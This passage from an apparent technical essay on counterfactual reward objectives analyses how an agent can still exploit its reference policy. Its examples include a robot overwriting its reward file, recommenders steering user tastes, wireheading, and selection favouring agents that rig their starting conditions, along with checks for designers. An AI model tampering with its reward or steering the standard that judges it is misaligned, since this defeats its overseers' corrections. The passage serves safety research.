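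Instability can also undermine the fallback for missed corrections. A counterfactual agent has no reason to avoid the parameter tiles on the rocks-and-diamonds board, because the actual parameters do not affect its score. If its shortest route crosses the rock tile, it flips that parameter from −1 to +1. The change has no effect until the user gives up on the reference policy and installs the process that returns the implemented function, and then the agent starts collecting rocks.

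### Signs of each failure

Designers can look for most of these failures before anybody gets hurt if they record the counterfactual reward function and can run the reference policy in a simulator. The checks below follow from the worked cases, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy learns too little | Give the simulated user different wishes | The counterfactual reward function stays the same |
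| The reference world misses corrections | Compare the counterfactual and implemented functions after each update | The gap persists and the agent's behaviour does not change |
| The reference world is abnormal | Read the feedback predicted for it | People comment on a broken, idle or missing machine |
| The reference policy misbehaves | Run it alone and inspect the protected state | The state changes in ways nobody would accept, or the agent's plans keep failing at the same point |
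| The protected state is unstable | Track the state while the agent works | It drifts faster than it does under the reference policy |

Some of these signs can have other causes. Designers should also expect a persistent gap between the two reward functions after an intruder changes the implemented one, so somebody has to find out who made the update and why. Plans that keep failing at the same point may come from a bad model of the world instead of a bad reference policy. Running the reference policy alone helps to distinguish these two causes.

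Drift in the protected state could be a side effect, or it could mean that the agent still responds to the old incentive through a proxy. Designers can test which it is by changing what the agent could earn through the protected state. In the game, they could make the mace cheaper than the longsword and let the system learn the new prices. If the ranking determines its predictions, the system should remain indifferent between the two opponents. If it stops choosing opponents with maces, it had still been choosing them in order to sell the maces.

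## When the agent can exploit the reference policy

A poor reference policy can do harm even when the agent cannot change the standard. Some designs also let the agent's behaviour change the standard. The agent can then score higher by making the reference world more favourable, which restores the incentive designers wanted to remove.

In a causal influence diagram, the danger is a directed path from the agent's decision through the reference value $\bar z$ to the reward. The rule from Farquhar and colleagues, that $\bar z$ must not depend on the present action, removes this path for a single decision. But training selects whole policies, and a policy can affect $\bar z$ in ways that no single decision can, such as through the state it leaves behind or the data people later collect.

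### Starting conditions

If the reference world branches from the present at each decision, everything the agent has already done becomes part of that world's starting point. This matters in the barging example, where the fixed-state method assumes that the person blocking the short path stays where they are now. The calculation below uses the published payoffs and adds a discount factor of 0.9.

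At the first decision, taking the long path is worth 1. Barging earns nothing immediately, and with the person still assumed to be on the path, the best next move is the long path. Barging is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent takes the long path. Barging would change the baseline for the second decision, but this adds nothing to the value of barging at the first.

Now suppose the designers use Q-learning. The agent barges once by accident and finds the person in the river. The new baseline keeps the person there, so the short path is worth 10. If the agent uses this value to update its estimate for the first step, barging becomes worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent starts to barge on purpose. The designers have applied the fixed-state method correctly at every step, but the update credits barging with the benefit of the new baseline that barging caused.

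Let $V(s',z')$ be the estimated value of the next state, with robust part $s'$ and delicate part $z'$. The two updates aim at different targets:

$$\text{unsafe: } r+\gamma V(s',z'),\qquad\text{safe: } r+\gamma V(s',\bar z').$$

The safe target uses $\bar z'$, the delicate state predicted by the first decision's baseline, in which the person is still on the path. With a policy baseline, designers must also keep the whole course of the delicate state predicted at the first decision. If they restarted the simulation from the agent's new position, that position could affect the prediction.

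It might seem simpler to train the agent to care only about its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
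| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step. An agent that considers only the current reward should therefore defect, and simple policy-gradient agents with a discount factor of zero almost always did. Adding population-based training, which replaces the worst-scoring agents with copies of the best, led many agents to cooperate. Selection had favoured agents that improved their own starting conditions, even though no agent was learning from later rewards.

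Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time even though its value estimates did not credit actions with later rewards. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action tends to receive a reward of −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can estimate that cooperating is at least as good as defecting. These tests did not involve a reference policy, but they show that designers cannot rely on a discount factor of zero to stop an agent from giving up immediate reward for a better next starting point.

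### The agent's own later actions

The formal path-specific objective replaces only the present action with a default. Later actions in the reference world still come from $\pi$, the policy the agent currently expects to follow, so if that policy includes tampering, the reference world does too.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three steps left. It can collect a box or park in the first step, its current policy overwrites its reward file in the second, and it receives its reward in the third. The intact reward function gives a reward of 1 if the robot has a box to deliver and 0 if it is parked. The overwritten one gives 5 if it is parked and 0 for a delivery. The default action is to wait.

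| Source of later actions in the reference world | Reference file at step 3 | Score for collecting the box | Score for parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed policy that never opens the file | Intact | 1 | 0 |
| The robot's current policy | Overwritten | 0 | 5 |

The robot's first action does not affect the file in either row, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the file at that step. When its own policy is the source, it still parks, because it expects to overwrite the file later. At the second step, the objective replaces overwriting with waiting, so the reference file stays intact and the robot gains nothing by overwriting. The robot may then leave the file alone, but it has already left the box behind.

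The incentive is stronger if training compares whole policies by their score at the first step. A policy that collects the box and leaves the file alone scores 1, while one that parks and then overwrites the file scores 5. Evolution strategies or population-based training could therefore select for tampering, even though no single decision to tamper raises the score. The policy determines a later action in the reference world, which changes the reference file and therefore the reward.

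Farquhar and colleagues require that $\bar z$ not depend on the current policy because the usual convergence proofs assume that the rules for scoring actions stay fixed while the agent learns. Here the score for parking changes from 5 to 0 if the robot stops planning to overwrite the file, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. Learning may then fail to settle on a policy, as in Taylor's shutdown example, where each choice of behaviour made a different one look better.

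A policy baseline avoids this by using a fixed policy $\bar\pi$ to choose every later action that affects the reference value. Decoupled approval instead uses the agent's current policy as its reference, so it needs a separate argument that tampering cancels out in the average update.

### A reference policy learned from affected data

Designers may train a reference policy to imitate people and update it as they collect new data. If those people work with the agent, the agent can influence what the next version learns. For example, customer-service staff might copy a chatbot's habit of asking for top ratings. A reference policy trained on the staff's latest conversations would then ask for top ratings too, and the standard would treat the extra ratings the chatbot gets by asking as legitimate.

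The agent's actions change people's behaviour, which changes the data. The data then change the reference policy, which affects the agent's later scores.

Krueger and colleagues showed the first part in the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated.

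When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training only if the recommender's accuracy was above 60%. At low accuracy, it changed them less. The researchers had built these changes in users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can strengthen a system's influence on its own data, but not how large that influence would be on a real platform.

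The second part remains conjecture, because the simulation had no reference policy that learned from the changed data. An agent would have an incentive to influence such a policy if training rewarded the agent for results after the policy's next update.

A reference policy can also drift if designers retrain it on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose they penalise the agent's KL divergence from the reference policy with a weight of 1, and tampering adds 0.7 to the reward for an episode. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of tampering by $e^{0.7}\approx2$. If the reference policy tampers in one episode in 1,000, the agent tampers in about two in 1,000. The designers then use the agent's behaviour as the new reference and train again. After ten rounds, the agent tampers in about half of all episodes, although it stays close to the latest reference policy in every round.

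This happens without any plan to change the reference policy. If three-quarters of the data for each new reference policy came from the original one and a quarter from the agent, the agent's rate would instead level off at about three episodes in 1,000. These figures are illustrative and assume that the gain from tampering stays the same in every round.

Designers can prevent this by learning the reference policy only from data collected before deployment, or only from people whom the agent cannot affect. The second option may be hard because people who never use the system can still copy those who do.

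### An estimate the agent can steer

An agent that cannot change the reference world may still try to change its own estimate of it. If the agent reasons correctly, it cannot expect to move the estimate in a direction of its choice. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the reward function in the reference world, $a$ the agent's action and $d$ what it observes afterwards. Its average belief after the observation is

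$$\sum_dP(d\mid a)\,P(\tilde\theta\mid d,a)=\sum_dP(\tilde\theta,d\mid a)=P(\tilde\theta\mid a)=P(\tilde\theta).$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the probabilities of all possible observations. The last step holds because the agent's action cannot affect the reference world. The agent may expect to become more certain, but its average future belief equals its present one. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and Armstrong and colleagues show that the expected reward function of any unriggable learning process is one.

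The argument assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities to predict an observation and to interpret it. An agent can therefore have a wrong model without seeing any way to steer its belief. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks that a fool who always says "rocks" is an honest adviser. If it considers rocks and diamonds equally likely, it expects the fool to say "diamonds" half the time. It may ask the fool and end up with a false belief, but it would not be asking in order to reach that belief.

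The agent has this incentive once it has learned what the fool will say but still treats the answer as honest. This is plausible because an agent can learn from experience what an adviser tends to say, while its designers may have fixed how it interprets the advice.

This example adapts figures from Everitt and colleagues. The reference policy would ask an honest expert, who is equally likely to say "rocks" or "diamonds". The agent can ask one question and then try once to collect something. As before, it always succeeds if it tries to collect a rock, but only a quarter of the time if it tries to collect a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it collects what the expert would have named.

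| What the agent does | Average later belief in "rocks" | Reward the agent expects | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nobody and collects a rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks the expert | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Asks the fool but ignores the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks the fool, knowing the answer, and believes it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The expert's answer is valuable because it tells the agent what to collect, even though the answer does not favour rocks on average. An agent with mismatched models prefers the fool because it expects to become certain that the reference world rewards rocks, which are easier to collect. This certainty adds nothing to the agent's actual reward.

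*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a condition that would prevent this. An agent wireheads when it tampers with its own reward signal. The proposed agent has two belief distributions, which agree as long as nothing has distorted the signal. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report a reward of 1, the distributions can disagree. The agent may take only actions that keep them consistent, and the paper proves that this removes the incentive to wirehead.

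If applied to advice, the condition would rule out asking the fool, because the agent's predictive model gives the answer "rocks" a probability of 1, while the model the agent uses to interpret advice gives 0.5. The condition would allow asking the expert, because both models give 0.5.

The condition does not guarantee good evidence. If the fool tossed a fair coin to choose an answer, both models would again give 0.5, so the agent could ask, believe the answer and earn only 0.31 on average. The agent would be badly misinformed, but it could not choose the direction of the error.

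### Reused comparison worlds

In Krueger and colleagues' context-swapping, $N$ agents rotate through $N$ copies of an environment, switching copies after every step. An agent that makes one copy more rewarding leaves the benefit to the next agent. Population-based training compares the agents' scores, so helping the next agent also puts the first agent at a disadvantage.

The method works best when $N$ is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, because then no agent returns to a copy before the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma test, context-swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with ten agents and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

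Farquhar and colleagues noted that a weaker form of the incentive remains because each agent comes back after $K$ steps. Suppose a recommender can change users' tastes, and doing so lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 but adds 0.1 to the reward at each of the next 100 steps, whichever recommender is present.

| Steps before the recommender returns | Later visits that benefit | Net gain to the recommender |
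|---|---|---|
| 1 (no swapping) | 100 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | −0.3 |

A larger pool removes the gain from this change, but a longer-lasting change could still produce a gain. If the change were permanent and later rewards counted in full, no finite pool would be large enough. Designers can prevent this by giving the recommender a fresh copy each time, restored from a state saved before any recommender acted.

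Real users cannot be restored in this way. If a site showed each user random articles for one week in ten and used that week as the standard for judging its recommender, users would still have the tastes they had acquired during the other nine weeks. A permanent comparison group would avoid this, but its members would never receive the normal service, and they might still pick up new tastes from other users.

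### What the remedies cost

Designers can fix the reference policy in advance or branch the reference world from a moment before deployment, but neither remedy rules out every way the agent could exploit the policy.

| Route | Does a policy fixed in advance close it? | Does branching before deployment close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | No | Yes |
| The agent's own later actions | Yes | No |
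| A reference policy learned from affected data | Yes | No |
| An estimate the agent can steer | No | No |
| Reused comparison worlds | No | Yes, with a fresh copy for each comparison |

A fixed policy becomes outdated. If a warehouse adds a new loading dock, a policy fixed beforehand may do nothing useful there, so the reference world will contain little feedback about how the robot should use it. Updating the policy would help, but it would again give the agent something to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify while they run. They leave open whether such processes exist.

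Branching before deployment makes the reference world harder to predict. If a model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps without a mistake. Designers who choose an early branch time to protect the starting conditions therefore rely more on the agent's estimate, which neither remedy protects. The agent may also ignore more of the corrections people have made since deployment.

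Another precaution is to limit the reference policy's competence, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, but a weak policy may also learn less from people. Limiting competence also doesn't stop the agent from altering the conditions the reference policy starts from. If a robot leaves its reward file open and the reference world branches from that moment, a clumsy reference policy may change the file by accident, whereas a more capable one might have closed it.

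Choosing when to branch is the hardest of these trade-offs. Designers could compromise by starting a new branch each month and ending each training episode at the same moment, so that no value estimate carries over from one branch to the next. They would also have to avoid selecting agents by their results over several months. Otherwise, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, selection could favour agents that prepare a better start for the next episode.
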